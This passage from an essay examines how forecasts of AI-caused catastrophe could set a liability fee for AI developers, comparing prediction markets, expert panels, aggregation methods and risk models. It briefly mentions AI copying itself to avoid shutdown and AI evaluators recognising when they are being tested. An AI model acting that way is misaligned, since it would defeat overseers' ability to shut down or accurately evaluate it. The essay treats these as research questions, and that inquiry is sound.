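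The Manifold price for 2100 is 14%, seven times the Metaculus forecast for nearly the same event. Since nobody can collect winnings after extinction, traders who think the price is too low have no reason to correct it. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play currency).

A market on a smaller disaster avoids that problem but may attract few traders. Another Manifold question, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, had only eight traders and 338 units of play money traded in February 2026. Its prices implied a 3% chance by 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. The question also excludes deaths if the system's operators knew about the risk and ignored it, which would rule out many of the accidents that a fee is supposed to discourage.

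Metaculus has also asked about catastrophe in steps. Its forecasters gave a 35% chance that at least 10% of humanity will die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 27% chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. Together these imply about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Multiplying by that figure as well gives about a 2.8% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity, reasonably close to the 2% for fewer than 5,000 survivors.

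People bet real money on less extreme events. In early 2026 Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a scenario in which AI causes high unemployment and a stock market crash in 2027. Kalshi soon had a market on it, with a probability of about 30%. This is the closest yet to the process Trout and Carpenter describe, in which someone writes a scenario and other people put a probability on it. It happened without a fee, but the scenario was an economic shock that traders would survive and could profit from.

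### Why discussion did not settle the matter

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. The concerned participants were all specialists recruited through the effective altruism community or staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

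The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking online. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their disagreement. The groups also agreed about much of the technology. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would then go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median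 date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, including large mammals on most continents.

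The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups, so an agency that waited for it would still face most of the disagreement.

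Another strong crux was whether a participant's peers changed their minds. This suggests that people in each group rely partly on each other's opinions, so ten similar answers from one group may be much weaker evidence than ten independent answers.

Estimates also seem to depend on people's general outlook. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed in the tournament may also have been unusual, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The format of the question can affect estimates too. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a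 million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about these questions.

The two groups in the 2023 project disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the whole period. A yearly fee depends on when the danger comes, and the forecasts for 2100 still differed by a factor of about 170.

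### What the disagreement does to a fee

If an agency caps the cost of extinction at $16 trillion, as in the earlier table, the expected loss by 2100 is $61 billion using the superforecasters' probability of 0.38% and $480 billion using the AI experts' 3%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the charge for the whole industry would be about $0.8 billion a year using the superforecasters' estimate and $6.2 billion a year, almost eight times as much, using the experts'.

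Using a single panel doesn't remove the problem, because the agency still has to combine its members' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The median is the middle answer, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of all five.

| Method | Combined probability | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8% | $48 billion |
| Median | 1% | $10 billion |
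| Geometric mean | 0.57% | $5.7 billion |

The most worried expert has the greatest influence on the mean. If that expert said 10% instead of 20%, the mean would give a fee of $28 billion, while the median would not change. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the least worried expert. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would give a fee of $2.3 billion. If that expert answered zero, the fee would be zero whatever the other four answered, which makes the geometric mean a dangerous choice for a survey that includes AI developers.

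Real forecasts can be just as uneven. By October 2024, 70 people had answered the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. The median answer was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%. By October 2025, the site's forecast was 2%.

In theory, the mean is the best choice, because if each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the average of their expected losses, or $48 billion. But the agency may have no reason to trust them equally, and a few extreme answers could make the fee unpayable. The median is harder for a small group to manipulate, but it ignores how high the highest estimates are. The agency should choose a method before it sees the answers, because afterwards everyone will know which method favors them.

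### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. Car insurers can estimate risk from accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones occur, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

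That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. For a $1 trillion loss, risks of 12% and 0.25% would give fees of $120 billion and $2.5 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records could show which forecasters to believe. They imagine two forecasters who always give the true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart by logarithmic score and about a trillion by Brier score. This overstates the difficulty for an agency, which could ask only about rare events and count how many happened. Around 1,000 forecasts would then usually be enough to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, but collecting them could take decades,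 as calculated earlier.

Most estimates may be too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it. Scoring rules can also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is unlimited if an event the forecaster called impossible happens. An unsure forecaster therefore does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, which can be well above the median. The mean is still the right probability to use when setting a fee, because the expected loss depends on the average. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, that average is 0.505%.

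Their political argument is harder to answer. A government that imposes a large cost should be able to explain it to the people who pay, and a disputed guess is a weak explanation. A developer that owed $30 billion under the experts' estimate could reasonably ask why it didn't owe the $3.8 billion implied by the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor trust the superforecasters more, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range questions, so the groups' records don't justify choosing the lower figure.

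One reply is that a government can't avoid using a probability, because refusing to choose one has the same effect as choosing a low one. Suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A government that rejects the precaution because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the chance were below 0.02%. Charging no fee treats the expected loss as zero. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), an account of a panel with Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, makes the related point that probabilities can be useful whenever people must act under uncertainty, if they update their estimates as they learn more.

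A reader of the essay also objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If that risk is so uncertain, the reader argued, it is hard to be confident about what would raise or lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but the reader answered that policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high.

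Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can help governments, and their objection is much weaker for short-range harms such as cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The higher forecast is about 50% above the lower, a much smaller gap than a factor of eight or 170, and each year's total will help show which is closer.

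### Building an estimate from smaller steps

Risk modellers try to make up for the missing theory by dividing a disaster into steps that people can judge separately. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees of conditional questions, in which each forecast assumes a particular answer to the previous question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two newer methods and reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom had developed the methods.

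One method, which the cyberattack models described earlier use, starts with a specific scenario. Modellers estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They take the figures for attacks without AI from past data, then ask experts how much a given AI system would raise each one. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range of yearly losses. The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors. Changing one factor, such as the strength of a company's defenses, changes the probabilities of those that depend on it. The network is meant to show whether a risk has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as pausing a model's release.

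Both methods show which guesses matter most, but multiplying many guesses can produce large errors. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one skill determines whether all five succeed, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. For an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss per attempt is about $0.3 billion in the first case and $5 billion in the second.

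AI skills tend to improve together, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current models still treat the steps as independent, partly because the links are hard to estimate. Five quantities have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45.

The workshop participants raised several other problems. Models that cover only a few scenarios probably give totals that are too low. Most models also assume that attackers and defenders keep the same tactics, when both adapt within days or weeks. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers check flood models against past floods. Modellers can test whether changing one guess sharply changes the result, but a result that passes this test can still be wrong.

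Finding enough experts is difficult too, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some modellers have therefore asked language models to stand in for experts. This is cheap, and in some studies the answers have correlated closely with those of human experts. But correlation doesn't show that the estimates are right, since they could all be ten times too low and still correlate perfectly with the true values. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning when AI systems judge the danger of systems like themselves, especially if the systems doing the judging get better at recognizing when people are evaluating them.

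The participants thought the field should compare several models. Suppose one model puts the yearly loss from AI-enabled cyberattacks at $1 billion and another puts it at $20 billion, but both show that faster software updates would prevent more damage than staff training. A government could use that agreement to decide which safeguard to require, but it still wouldn't know which loss estimate to use when charging developers.
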